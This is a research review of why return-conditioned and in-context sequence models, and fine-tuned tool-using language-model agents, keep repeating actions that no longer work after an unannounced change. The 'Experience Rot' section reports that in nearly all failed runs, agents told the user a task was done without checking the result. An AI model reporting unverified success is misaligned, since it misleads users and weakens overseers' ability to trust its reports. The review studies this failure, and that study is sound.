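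Paster and colleagues also give an exact condition for when a model of this kind can reliably reach a goal. Knowing that a recorded trajectory reached the goal must not change the prediction of how the environment responded along the way. Winning a gamble violates this condition, and so does a hidden regime. Before the return is known, the probability that a trip on A pays 10 is 94%. Once the return is known to be 10, that probability is 100%, because the return reveals the regime. In both cases the successful record combines an action that the agent can repeat with a circumstance that it can't. Russo writes that a policy which imitates such actions "cannot re-create the luck", and the same is true of last year's pay scheme.

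The comparison fails because a regime persists. A gambler who loses today has the same odds tomorrow, but a rider who earns 1 on route A has learned what A will earn until the next shift. If the rider switches to B after that trip, ten trips earn 55 in total, compared with 10 for staying on A. Persistence also makes the error worse for an agent that ignores the evidence, because its bad results don't average out against good ones.

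For the same reason, the method for correcting luck doesn't solve this problem. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, sorts trajectories into groups whose labels don't help predict the environment's random outcomes, then replaces each trajectory's return with its group's average and trains the model on those averages. This works well against luck. In the gambling task, ESPER earned the maximum of 1.0 and the Decision Transformer earned −0.02, and in the 2048 task their best success rates were 81% and 57%. But if one group holds the trips on A and another the trips on B, the pooled averages are 9.42 and 2.87, so a high target still selects A. Choosing A would be sensible if the regime were drawn at random each morning in the log's proportions, but it is wrong for as long as the new regime lasts.

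An agent needs the average under the current regime, and it can sometimes infer that regime without being told. In the Frozen Lake experiment in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025), Rentschler and Roberts changed the holes, the map size, and the start and goal positions after 30 episodes without informing the agent. Averaged over 50 repetitions, performance dropped at the change and then returned almost to its earlier level, which they attribute to the agent giving priority to recent interactions. The theory of Chen and colleagues on changing environments likewise shows that a transformer can carry out strategies that forget old information and start again. Both results show that a sequence model can infer a shift, but neither concerns a model that must also satisfy a target return, so they don't show that a return-conditioned model will do the same.

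### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Recent fixes for return conditioning address other weaknesses, such as scarce high returns, insensitivity to the target and the inability to combine good parts of different trajectories. None of those described here is designed for a hidden shift. Several would make the model reproduce the old behaviour more reliably, because they help it learn more accurately a relation between actions and returns that no longer holds.

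Choosing the target automatically is one such repair. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the highest return-to-go in the data for each situation and uses it as the target. This lets an agent follow one trajectory to a junction and a better one from there. On nine simulated-robot datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark for learning from fixed data, the method scored 602 in total, against 524 for the best fixed target setting of a simpler return-conditioned model. In the log of 1,000 trips, however, the method would choose the highest return, 10, which is obsolete. It becomes useful after a shift if the situation shows which regime applies. Among records marked "new", the highest return is 6, and the method would choose it without the user having to know that number.

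Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rebalancing Return Coverage for Conditional Sequence Modeling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address the scarcity of high returns in many datasets. They find that training data needs good coverage of both expert-level returns and the full range of returns, and they rebalance it to provide both. Rebalancing could help a model learn from the 50 records with a return of 6. But giving more or less weight to all records with a return of 10 doesn't change which action they contain, so the model would still respond to a request for 10 with the same action.

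Yang and Zhang's repair makes the model respond properly to its target. They train a second network to estimate Q, the expected future reward of an action. During training they nudge the target up or down and penalise the model if the estimated value of its chosen action moves the other way. They prove, under idealised assumptions, that with a very high target the model chooses the action with the highest Q. An estimate of Q from the pooled log would again be about 9.42 for A and 2.87 for B. The repaired model would therefore move towards A as the user asked for more, and in the new regime each such step would lower its reward. An earlier repair, *ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2023), has the same limitation. It replaces the target return with an advantage, the amount by which an action's estimated value exceeds the average for its situation, and estimates from the pooled log give A the positive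 advantage.

The Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer would choose B without knowing the regime. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025), which builds on this method, deals with games in which a high recorded return may only mean that the opponent played badly. The earlier method labels each action with the return it would earn against the worst opponent. If one treats the regime as the opponent, the worst return is 1 for A and 2 for B, so the agent takes B and earns 6 in the new regime. This hedge earns 8 less per trip than A whenever the old regime is in force. It also depends on the numbers chosen here, since the same rule would have picked A if A had earned 3 in the new regime. The worst-case labels are accurate only when the environment responds deterministically, which the 2025 paper identifies as the earlier method's main weakness.

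The dependence on the log remains even with a second target. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that lets the user specify both a return and a limit on costs, such as safety violations. It derives a bound of the same form as Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theorem, but α now measures how well the data cover the combination of return and cost. A combination that was common under the old conditions would still appear well covered.

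Of these repairs, Yang and Zhang's was tested in conditions closest to a shift. They applied their model to a task in which the simulated runner must hold a given speed, and it performed competitively without retraining when they adjusted only the target return. A model that follows its target closely can therefore serve a changed purpose if the user knows about the change and can translate it into a suitable target return. In a hidden shift, the user lacks that knowledge. Methods that correct the old return labels for changed dynamics address the problem more directly, but they too need evidence of how the environment now behaves.

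## Why old evidence in the context can outweigh new evidence

An agent that adapts through its context can detect an unannounced shift from the results of its own actions, but context inertia can make it respond very late. If the model gives every entry in its context the same weight, the new rewards may have to match the old ones in number before its behaviour changes. A plausible cause of this equal weighting is training on lifetimes without shifts, where a lifetime is everything an agent experiences while its context persists. In such data, old observations are as informative as recent ones, so a model that fits the data well learns to weight them equally.

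### How a long record delays a change of mind

Suppose the courier firm has an old and a new pay scheme and doesn't tell riders which one applies. Payments vary from trip to trip, so a single trip is weak evidence. A payment typical of the old scheme is four times as likely under the old scheme as under the new, and the reverse holds for a payment typical of the new scheme. Let R be the odds of the old scheme against the new, starting at 1. A rider who assumes that the scheme never changes updates the odds by

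Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁ · Lₜ,

where Lₜ is 4 if payment t is typical of the old scheme and 1/4 if it is typical of the new one. After 20 payments typical of the old scheme, the odds are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion to 1. If the scheme then changes and every payment is typical of the new one, each payment divides the odds by 4. The rider needs 20 of them to get back to even odds. Shuffling the 40 payments would give the same result, so this rule ignores the clearest sign of a change, which is that all the old-type payments came first.

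Another rider assumes that before each trip the scheme switches with probability h. If p is the probability of the old scheme after the previous payment, this rider first allows for a switch and then applies the new payment:

p⁻ₜ = (1 − h) · pₜ₋₁ + h · (1 − pₜ₋₁),

Rₜ = p⁻ₜ / (1 − p⁻ₜ) · Lₜ.

The table gives the odds of the old scheme against the new one after 20 payments that favour the old scheme, followed by a run of payments that favour the new one.

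| Contrary payments | No switches assumed | h = 0.1% | h = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 trillion to 1 | 3,000 to 1 | 57 to 1 |
| 1 | 275 billion to 1 | 187 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 |
| 2 | 69 billion to 1 | 39 to 1 | 1 to 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.1 billion to 1 | 1 to 1.7 | 1 to 35 |
| 20 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 3,000 | 1 to 57 |

With h at 5%, the rider favours the new scheme after two contrary payments. A longer record does not change this, because the possibility of a switch before every trip keeps the odds in favour of the old scheme from rising above 57 to 1. After 200 old payments, this rider still needs only two contrary ones, while the rider who assumes no switches needs 200. Lengthening the old part of the context should therefore show which of the two rules an agent resembles.

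In the earlier example, the river road earned 9 euros and the ring road 6 under the old scheme, and 3 and 8 under the new one. If those are average earnings, the ring road becomes the better choice once the probability of the old scheme falls below 62.5%. Because of the delay, the rider who assumes no switches takes the river road 20 more times after the change and loses 100 euros, while the rider who assumes a 5% chance of a switch loses 10.

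Quick adaptation can also make a rider switch routes unnecessarily. With evidence of this strength, one payment in five points to the wrong scheme even when nothing has changed. Two misleading payments in a row, which have a probability of 4%, are enough to make the 5% rider leave a good route. The next typical payment then brings the probability of the old scheme back to 76%. How quickly a rider should adapt depends on how often the scheme really changes.

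### What a model learns from lifetimes without shifts

A trained network doesn't contain these formulas, but training to predict actions favours whatever use of the context predicts best on the training data. If every lifetime in that data contains a single task, the ideal predictor assumes the task never switches. In theory, this applies to the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, because Lee and colleagues' proof that it behaves like posterior sampling assumes one task behind the whole context. The random draw in posterior sampling does little to correct this. After 20 observations supporting the old regime and 10 supporting the new one, the odds still favour the old regime by about a million to 1, so the agent would try the new regime about once in a million draws.

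Whether a real transformer shows the same inertia depends on its attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the context. In the version that Chen and colleagues analyse in their theorem on changing environments, one attention head computes

h̄ᵢ = hᵢ + (1/i) · Σⱼ ReLU(⟨Q hᵢ, K hⱼ⟩) · V hⱼ,

where hⱼ is the entry at position j, the sum runs over all positions up to i, and Q, K and V are learned matrices. The product of Q hᵢ and K hⱼ is a relevance score, and the function ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. If the scores take no account of age, then 5 new entries after 200 old ones supply only 2.4% of the total weight. If the matrices give the old entries negative scores, those entries drop out completely. The architecture allows both, so the outcome depends on training.

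A network may also favour recent entries without having detected any change. Run and Ding warn that an agent trained on stationary tasks can pass a test in which the task changes this way. They suggest several checks, including shuffling the context and removing the rewards received after the change. Without those rewards, an agent that responds to changed rewards should stop adapting, whereas one that only favours recent entries may behave much as before.

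Enlarging the context doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a larger context admits more obsolete evidence along with more current evidence. Run and Ding raise a related concern about models that compress their history into a fixed-size internal state, which makes old information easy to keep but can make it hard to remove once it is invalid. They also cite a 2026 theory by Qin, Jiang and Zhu that interprets the gates in some of these models as learnable forgetting factors. A gate can shrink the influence of earlier entries at every step, much as the switching probability h does.

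### A proof that transformers can forget

Chen and colleagues' theorem bounds the dynamic regret of an agent that acts for T rounds, where the reward function may change from one round to the next. Dynamic regret here means the agent's shortfall against the best reward available in each round. The amount of change, Δ, is the largest change in any reward between consecutive rounds, summed over all rounds. J is one more than the number of times the reward function changes.

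The theorem rests on two main assumptions:

- The base learning algorithm produces an optimistic estimate of the attainable reward in each round, and the estimate stays reasonably accurate while conditions change only a little.
- For any margin ε, some transformer matches the base algorithm's action probabilities to within ε on a logarithmic scale.

Chen and colleagues concede that the second assumption may appear somewhat strong, but cite earlier proofs of it for two standard algorithms, LinUCB and Thompson Sampling. With enough training data and a large enough network, the regret is

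Õ(min{√(J·T), Δ^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T}),

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. With three changes, J is 4, and √(J·T) is 200 for 10,000 rounds and 2,000 for a million. The loss per round thus falls from 0.02 to 0.002, apart from the hidden factors. By comparison, the bound for a transformer that imitates plain LinUCB grows in proportion to T, so it does not guarantee that the average loss per round will shrink.

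The transformer in the proof achieves this by imitating MASTER, a method that Wei and Luo published in 2021. MASTER adds forgetting to an ordinary learning algorithm and needs no advance knowledge of how often or how much conditions change:

1. It divides time into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on.
2. Within each block, it starts fresh copies of the base algorithm at random, with lifespans of different lengths. In a block of 16 rounds, with the usual error rate of 1/√t, a 16-round copy always starts, a 4-round copy starts with probability 1/2 at every fourth round, and a 1-round copy starts with probability 1/4 at every round.
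3. When copies overlap, the one with the shortest lifespan chooses the action.
4. After each round, two tests look for a change. If either detects one, MASTER clears its memory and starts again with a block of one round.

One test checks whether rewards over the whole block are well below the algorithm's estimates, which suggests that conditions have got worse. The other checks whether a finished copy earned much more than the lowest estimate so far, which suggests that something has improved. The algorithm needs the short-lived copies to notice improvements. If the river road still pays 9 euros but the ring road rises from 6 to 12, a rider who always takes the river road gets no evidence of the change. A new copy does not yet prefer the river road, so it may try the ring road and find that it pays more.

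In the proof, the transformer's input contains several copies of the history, one for each window length. Its layers mask the parts outside the scheduled windows and select the shortest active window. When a test detects a change, a two-layer network clears the stored values. Chen and colleagues call this model a non-continuous transformer and use it to keep the proof simple, but they say the bounds also hold for a standard transformer.

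### From possible weights to trained weights

Even if suitable weights exist, training may not find them. Chen and colleagues address this with a supervised training scheme in which the network sees N recorded runs and learns to predict the action that a base algorithm would choose at each step. The base algorithm may use the complete run and the environment to produce these labels, so they can reflect a shift as soon as it happens. A log of past successes lacks these labels and contains only the actions that were taken.

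The guarantee also requires very large amounts of data and computation. N must be at least C·T³·log T, where C is an unspecified constant, and ε must be at most 1/T³. If C is 1, a run of 1,000 rounds requires about 7 billion training runs. The hidden layers in the construction grow as T·log₂T/ε, which gives about 10 trillion units. These sizes are sufficient for the proof, and a smaller network might suffice in practice. But they cast doubt on Chen and colleagues' remark that modern language models readily meet both conditions.

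The constants in MASTER also make the guarantee less useful for short runs. As Chen and colleagues state the method, in a run of 1,000 rounds the test for worse conditions triggers only if the estimates exceed the rewards by more than 40 on average. Estimates lie between 0 and 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 2, and the test never triggers unless someone lowers the threshold.

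The argument also appears to have a gap. The approximation theorem shows that some transformer comes close to the expert algorithm. In deriving the final rate, Chen and colleagues assume that the trained transformer is just as close, without separately arguing that training finds such a transformer. Their result is therefore stronger evidence about what a transformer can represent than about what it will learn.

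Their experiments provide separate evidence about training. A 16-layer GPT-2 model repeatedly chose among ten actions, each described by 32 numbers. The reward was a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise, and the model had to infer the hidden weights. In the milder test, rewards lay between 0 and 1 except in rounds 50–100 and 350–400, when they rose to between 3 and 4. The model, trained on 100,000 samples with rewards between 0 and 1, matched or beat LinUCB, Thompson Sampling and the MASTER versions of both.

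This success with unfamiliar reward levels doesn't show that the model can abandon an obsolete action. If the increase applies equally to all ten actions, the best action stays the same, as when the courier firm raises all its rates by a tenth. The test still isn't trivial, because a learner can overrate the actions it tried during the temporary increase.

The harder test does change the best action. Chen and colleagues multiplied the rewards by a wave, cos(2πbt), whose sign flips at regular intervals and turns the best action into the worst. Training included waves that flipped every 25, 33, 50 or 100 rounds. They then tested the model on two new waves for 200 rounds each. It did better than the other algorithms when the sign flipped about every 28 rounds, within the range it had trained on. When the sign flipped every 20 rounds, faster than anything in training, it no longer outperformed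 them. Chen and colleagues think this is probably because the training data contained too few examples of such rapid change.

Even this test requires only limited forgetting. The hidden weights stay the same throughout, so an agent that cleared its memory at every flip would lose observations that still help it estimate the weights. The agent instead needs to work out the current sign and reinterpret the old evidence.

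### Recovery on changing maps

In *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, Rentschler and Roberts train a model on changing conditions with a different objective. They train only a small adapter added to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. In the Frozen Lake task, the model moves across numbered tiles towards a goal while avoiding holes, without being shown the map. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move.

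The training method is a version of the Deep Q-Network, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action. The loss for a recorded action a after history h is

L = (r + γ · Q̄(h′, a*) − Q(h, a))²,

where r is the reward that followed, h′ is the history one step later, and a* is the action that the network then rates highest. Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the network, and γ is 0.9. After the last move of an episode, the target is the reward alone. Rentschler and Roberts multiply rewards by 30, so under good play the last move before the goal has a target value of 30, the move before it 27 and the one before that 24.3.

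Suppose that moving right from tile 5 led to the goal on the old map but leads into a hole on the new one. A model trained by imitation learns to predict "right" whenever the recorded player moved right, even if the player then fell in. A model trained with the value objective learns from the same record that this move is now worth zero, because its target depends on what followed the action. A model trained by imitation could also learn to adapt if the recorded players changed their behaviour on the new map, but one trained with the value objective can learn from their mistakes as well.

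Rentschler and Roberts trained separate models on three mixes of data. In one, successful episodes were five times as likely as failures to be selected; in another, failures were five times as likely as successes; the third was unweighted. Final rewards differed little, and the mix that favoured successes gave slightly worse results.

The model's recovery after the unannounced map change at episode 30 is the closest known demonstration of a sequence model overcoming old experience in its context. However, several features of the experiment made the change easier to handle:

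- The training sequences also changed maps, every 20 to 40 episodes. A change after 30 falls in the middle of that range.
- The changes included the start position and the size of the map. The model sees its tile number, so an unfamiliar start could reveal the change before any reward did.
- The evaluation procedure mixes in random moves during the first 20 episodes. The description of this experiment adds that the agent "was allowed to experiment in the new environment", which might mean that the random moves resumed after the change. If so, they would account for part of the recovery.

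The random moves matter because exploration was the model's main weakness. On unfamiliar maps without a shift, it usually avoided holes but often walked the same loop until it ran out of steps. It could therefore detect that the old route is useless and still fail to find the new goal. The experiment also has no paired comparison to show how much the old episodes slowed the recovery.

### Training with shifts inside the context

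Both experiments in which a model learned to change its actions used training sequences that contained changes. This fits the idea that a model learns from its training lifetimes how long to rely on old evidence, but doesn't prove it, because neither study trained an otherwise identical model without those changes. Chen and colleagues leave the effect of changing training data to future work. The Frozen Lake experiment used both the value objective and changing maps, so either or both could explain the recovery. Training four models, one for each combination of objective and fixed or changing maps, would separate their effects.

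Run and Ding cite two papers that move towards training on such data, one on lifelong in-context reinforcement learning (2024) and one on continual in-context reinforcement learning (2025). They also describe how to build suitable training sequences. One method pairs contexts that have the same observations but different rewards, so that the model can't identify the regime from the observations alone. Another inserts invalid demonstrations into a context that also contains current evidence. In some of these examples, the correct action should differ from both the most frequent action in the context and the action in the most successful old trajectory. Otherwise, a model could score well by copying either one.

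The training objective must favour using the new evidence. For behaviour cloning, Run and Ding advise against rewarding the model for repeating old actions after a shift. For a return-conditioned model, they recommend shifts after which the old actions can no longer achieve a high return. Value learning needs enough experience from after the shift to distinguish the regimes.

The timing of the shifts also affects what the model learns. In the courier example, a rider who assumes a 5% switching rate needs two contrary payments to favour the new scheme, while a rider who assumes 0.1% needs five. A model trained on frequent shifts may likewise abandon a good action too quickly when real shifts are rare. It may even learn when to expect a shift. If Rentschler and Roberts drew the interval evenly from 20 to 40 episodes, about half of the training maps had changed by episode 30, so a model could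 have learned to expect a new map around then. Moving the change to episode 10 or episode 100 would test whether the model responds to its rewards or to the time since the last change.

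## Outdated actions in language-model agents that use tools

Language-model agents act by writing commands, so researchers can rename a command or change what a number means, then count how often an agent still writes the old version. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, renamed commands that a model had learned through fine-tuning. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, changed tools that an agent had just used successfully, so the outdated call was in its context. These studies provide the most direct evidence so far that agents repeat outdated actions.

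### Old command names in the weights

Trajectory fine-tuning is a form of behaviour cloning. A strong model works through a set of tasks, and another model learns to predict the actions in the recorded runs. Gu and colleagues tested such agents with the command names from the agents' training data, then with new ones. One set of new names used synonyms, such as "press" for "click" in the shopping simulator WebShop and "navigate to" for "go to" in the household simulator ALFWorld. The other used meaningless codes such as z1 and z2. The prompt listed the new names with descriptions of the commands, and the tasks stayed the same. An agent that used an old name received an error message.

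The tests covered 16 environments from two collections, AgentBench and AgentGym. For AgentBench, Gu and colleagues used existing fine-tuned agents (Agent-FLAN and three sizes of AgentLM). For AgentGym, they fine-tuned two Qwen3 and two Gemma 3 models and tested each before and after fine-tuning. They also tested three OpenAI models for comparison. The table gives selected scores.

| Environment | Model | Original names | Synonyms | Codes |
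|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (AgentBench) | GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| WebShop (AgentBench) | AgentLM, middle size | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| ALFWorld (AgentGym) | Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| ALFWorld (AgentGym) | Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| SciWorld (AgentGym) | Gemma 3 4B before fine-tuning | 48.3 | 41.9 | 41.7 |
| SciWorld (AgentGym) | Gemma 3 4B after fine-tuning | 82.2 | 53.0 | 51.2 |

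In SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, fine-tuning improved Gemma's score by 34 points with the original names but by only about 10 with the new ones. In ALFWorld, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B did worse with new names than it had before fine-tuning.

Counts show more directly that the fine-tuned models went wrong by using old names. With synonyms in force, Gemma 3 4B used an old name 0.15 times per task in SciWorld and 0.01 times in ALFWorld before fine-tuning, and 13.2 and 5.5 times after it. Qwen3-8B almost never used old names before fine-tuning, and used them 3.7 and 0.8 times per task after it.

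Every old name triggered an error, so only the first such call in a task could come before any warning, and at least 12 of Gemma's 13 calls in SciWorld came after one. Some of these may have been first attempts at a different old name, because SciWorld has 26 renamed commands. But Gu and colleagues also give examples from WebShop and ALFWorld in which the agent writes an old command, receives an error message with the new name, and writes the old command again.

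Comparing behaviour before and after fine-tuning shows that the agent repeats the action because of its past record, which is the hardest part of stale imitation to establish. The model, tasks and prompt were the same, and only the training differed. The one exception is SQLGym, where Gemma 3 4B used the old name 6.9 times per task before fine-tuning and 0.4 times after. That name was the usual label for a block of SQL code, which the model had probably learned in its original training.

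### What falling scores leave open

Falling scores alone are weaker evidence than the counts. GPT-5-mini's score in AgentBench's version of WebShop also fell, from 36.2 with the original names to 1.3 with codes, so the codes may have made the task harder for any model. Fine-tuning can also damage a model's general abilities. Even with the original names, it reduced Qwen3-8B's success rate from 80% to 16% in a maze game and from 88% to 20% in the word game Wordle. A model damaged in this way might fail to follow new instructions even if it had no particular tendency to follow the old ones.

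In another test, Gu and colleagues made both names valid and measured which one the agent preferred:

IR = exp((1/K) · Σₖ log((oₖ + 1)/(nₖ + 1))),

where K is the number of tasks, and oₖ and nₖ count the uses of the original names and their synonyms in task k. A value of 1 means no preference. Fine-tuning raised Gemma 3 4B's value in SciWorld from 0.88 to 7.69. In AgentBench's WebShop, however, the two AgentLM models tested scored 1.00 and 0.93, although AgentLM had failed almost completely there when only the new names worked. The formula also gives 1 for a task in which the agent uses neither name, so this result doesn't settle whether an attachment to the old names caused the failure.

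Gu and colleagues suggest that agents memorise names when they have to learn many commands from few examples. SciWorld and ALFWorld, with 26 and 13 commands, fit this idea. The two versions of WebShop also fit it, although the underlying models differ too. AgentBench's training data has 351 WebShop runs and AgentGym's has 3,930, and the Qwen3-8B model trained on the larger set fell only from 86.4 to 80.4 when synonyms replaced the command names. The Weather environment contradicts the idea. It has 19 commands and only 311 training runs, yet the fine-tuned agents almost never used old names there.

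Longer training doesn't reliably remove the behaviour either. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for eight passes through the data, the gap between original and new names widened and then narrowed in a database environment, but persisted throughout in SciWorld.

### Why a repeated error need not be an old habit

One possible reason fine-tuned agents ignore error messages is that they learn to predict actions but not results. In standard fine-tuning, the input includes the environment's responses, but the loss covers only the agent's own words. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, compared this with training two Qwen3 models to predict the responses as well, using 50,000 recorded terminal sessions. After training on actions alone, the models predicted terminal output worse than they had before. Training on both actions and responses avoided this decline.

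An agent that can't predict what a command will do may be slow to learn from its failure. But Zhang and colleagues didn't change any commands, so their experiment doesn't test whether the agent would drop an outdated one. Even a large rise in repeated errors after action-only training would not by itself be evidence of obsolete behaviour. A command may fail because it was wrong from the start, for instance because of a misspelt file name, and then there is no earlier success to imitate. It may also fail because of a temporary fault. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) adds random timeouts to its tasks, and the right response to those is to retry the command. A repeated error is stale imitation only if the agent repeats the command because it used to succeed. Counting repeated errors would also miss cases where an agent acts on outdated knowledge without causing an error.

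Training a model to predict responses is not an established remedy for obsolete behaviour. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the benefits appeared mostly after further reinforcement learning and depended on model size. On a terminal benchmark, it raised the smaller model's single-attempt success rate from 5.6% to 7.2%. It lowered the larger model's single-attempt rate from 12.3% to 11.0%, but raised the share of tasks that model solved within sixteen attempts from 23.6% to 27.0%. If the logs predate a shift, training on responses would also teach the model the old consequences of its actions.

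### Old calls in the context

Xu and colleagues built a small calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. In some pairs, a field or value changes. For example, a calendar event's participants are listed under "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. In other pairs, a number keeps its range but changes its meaning, so priority 1 is the highest in one version and the lowest in the other. The changes are silent because the service accepts a request in the old form and returns the usual confirmation, even though an event created with the outdated participant field has no participants.

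An agent first completes a task on one version, then receives a similar task in the same conversation. The second task runs on either the same version (valid experience) or the other one (out-of-date experience). A third group of agents starts with the second task, with no experience. The researchers keep only successful earlier attempts, so every out-of-date record would pass a quality filter.

The six models tested were Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Muse-Glimmer-30B. The table shows how often the agents completed the second task correctly.

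| What changed | Where the agent could read about it | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field or value | Tool definition in the prompt | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Field or value | Documentation only | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Meaning of a number | Documentation only | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Meaning of a number | Nowhere | 63% | 100% | 23% |

The first row comes close to the paired test that Run and Ding propose. The current tool definition gives valid evidence of the new conditions, and agents without experience always use it correctly. Adding one old success to the context lowers the success rate by 51 points. Adding valid experience of the same kind doesn't lower it, so the longer context can't explain the drop. But the experiment doesn't measure recovery time, because each run ends after the second task.

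Experienced agents fail mainly because they stop checking. When only the documentation listed the fields, every agent without experience searched it before making a change, but at most 6% of agents with experience did, whether or not that experience was still valid. Agents with valid experience and agents with outdated experience mentioned the earlier task about equally often in their written reasoning, so they showed no sign of recognizing whether their experience was outdated. In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done.

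An agent that made an outdated call could still recover by reading back what the service had stored. Xu and colleagues examined 350 runs in which the agent had out-of-date experience and the tool definition listed the current fields, although it did not always reveal the change. In 97 of these runs, the agent began with an outdated call and then read back the result, and 94 of those succeeded. Of the 184 that began with an outdated call and didn't read back the result, one succeeded. The six models differed greatly in how often they checked, so an average across them can mislead. Qwen3.8-Flash used the old form in 88% of its runs but always checked the result, and it completed every task. MiniMax-M3 never checked and completed 5% of its tasks. The tests included no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

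### When experience helps

When the documentation is incomplete and the tool has not changed, the comparison reverses and experienced agents do better than new ones. In the last row of the table, the documentation gives a number's range but not its meaning, which only the user's request in the earlier task explained. Valid experience raised success from 63% to 100%. Agents without it relied on common conventions, so they always succeeded when January was month 1 but only 40% of the time when it was month 0.

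Out-of-date experience lowers success to 23%. The agent's first outdated call is reasonable, because it has been told what the numbers mean and nothing in its context suggests a change. Its mistake is to report success without checking the result. If p is the probability that the tool has changed since the agent last used it, and the measured rates hold, an experienced agent succeeds in 100 − 77p per cent of tasks. This exceeds the 63% success rate without experience as long as p is below about 0.48, so discarding all experience would be a poor policy for tools that rarely change.

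Old experience can be useful even after a change. In another set of tasks, the final request depended on information from the earlier request, such as who belonged to "my review panel". Xu and colleagues stored that information in four ways, including a memory file of notes that the agent wrote for itself, retrieved memory containing the three notes most relevant to the request, and a skill, which is a script that the agent wrote to use again, along with its notes.

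| Where the agent kept its experience | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 7% | 100% | 47% |
| Memory file | 7% | 99% | 72% |
| Retrieved memory | 10% | 96% | 76% |
| Skill | 3% | 91% | 61% |

Outdated experience is still much better than none here, because it contains the panel members' names, which the agent needs and which haven't changed. In 95–100% of runs, the first call contained the right information, sometimes in the wrong field. A filter that deleted the whole record would remove the outdated field name but also information the agent needs to complete the task, which is a form of over-forgetting.

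*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) added outdated records to several memory systems and found a statistically significant effect in only one, a hybrid design, after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the study's hard tasks, one system retrieved the correct current value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. An agent may therefore fail to use a record in its context, whether the record is current or outdated.

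### The effect of more experience

Xu and colleagues also varied the number of earlier tasks in the conversation. Success was 46%, 33% and 26% with one, three and ten out-of-date tasks, but stayed at 97–100% with valid experience. The gap between the two conditions was 54 percentage points with one task. The next two tasks together widened it by 12 points, and the following seven by about 5.

A single success causes most of the harm, which fits stale imitation better than context inertia. Inertia may still contribute, because the later tasks add some harm. A stronger test of inertia would let the agent gather new evidence after the change and measure how much it needs before it adapts.

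### Announcing the change and pointing to the documentation

A simple remedy would be to tell the agent that the tool has changed. Xu and colleagues tried this and several other additions with agents whose conversations contained out-of-date experience.

| Addition | Success with complete documentation | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 4.0 |
| Version number and notice of the update | 50% | 3.9 |
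| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation | 29% | 4.0 |
| The same instruction in the user's request | 99% | 3.7 |
| Documentation in the system prompt | 54% | 3.5 |
| Documentation in the user's request | 99% | 2.9 |
| Instruction to read back and correct the result | 91% | 6.5 |
| Service returns the stored result after each change | 79% | 4.6 |

The announcement gave the date of the update and referred the agent to the documentation, but raised success by only four points. The position of an instruction mattered much more than its presence. When the system prompt told agents to read the documentation first, 98% obeyed in the earlier task but only 4% in the later one. The instruction may have done harm by putting the old documentation into the conversation. When the same instruction appeared in the user's final request, every agent searched.

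Reading the documentation helps only if it contains the answer. When the documentation omitted the meaning of a number, the instruction in the request again made every agent search, but success rose only from 23% to 25%. Reading back the result raised success to 69%, but took 10.6 model calls per task, compared with 3.1 for an agent with valid experience. When nothing had changed and the agent's experience was still valid, the instruction to read the documentation increased input tokens by 40% without raising success.

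*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey by Pengfei Du, recommends storing version numbers with records of tool use and checking those records against the current interface. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that a version label helps little if the agent itself has to act on it. Adding a label to the memory file cut the loss caused by out-of-date experience from 27 points to 20, while placing the current documentation beside the file cut it to 10. Software outside the model could instead reject any request that contains an unknown field. Xu and colleagues didn't test this, and Gu and colleagues' fine-tuned agents sometimes repeated old commands even after such a rejection.

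### How far the findings apply to return-conditioned models

Trajectory fine-tuning and the Decision Transformer both train a model to predict recorded actions. Both can teach the model which action led to success without teaching it why the action worked. Gu and colleagues' results therefore make it more plausible that a return-conditioned model would keep repeating an outdated action it learned in training, even when its context contains evidence against that action.

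None of these agents receives a target return, so the studies don't test whether asking for a high one selects the old regime. Training only on successful runs is the nearest equivalent in tool-using agents, but a user can't adjust that at run time to see whether the old behaviour becomes more frequent.

Language-model agents can also use their knowledge of language. An agent that understands "navigate to" can adapt without trial and error, while a game-playing Decision Transformer receives numbered actions with no descriptions. But familiar wording may also lead a language-model agent to repeat outdated actions. In AgentGym's WebShop, the fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B used old names 4.0 times per task when the new names were synonyms and 0.1 times when they were codes.

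In ScrambleToolBench, Toh and colleagues gave 28 tools random names and removed their descriptions, so agents had to discover by trial what each one did. On average, the models completed 93% of five-task episodes with readable names, 32% with random names, and 23% when some of the random names also swapped functions between tasks. Most of the drop therefore occurred before any tool changed its function. The strongest models coped well with the swaps alone, and Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 20 of its episodes. A Decision Transformer trained on a single game lacks general knowledge comparable to that of these models.

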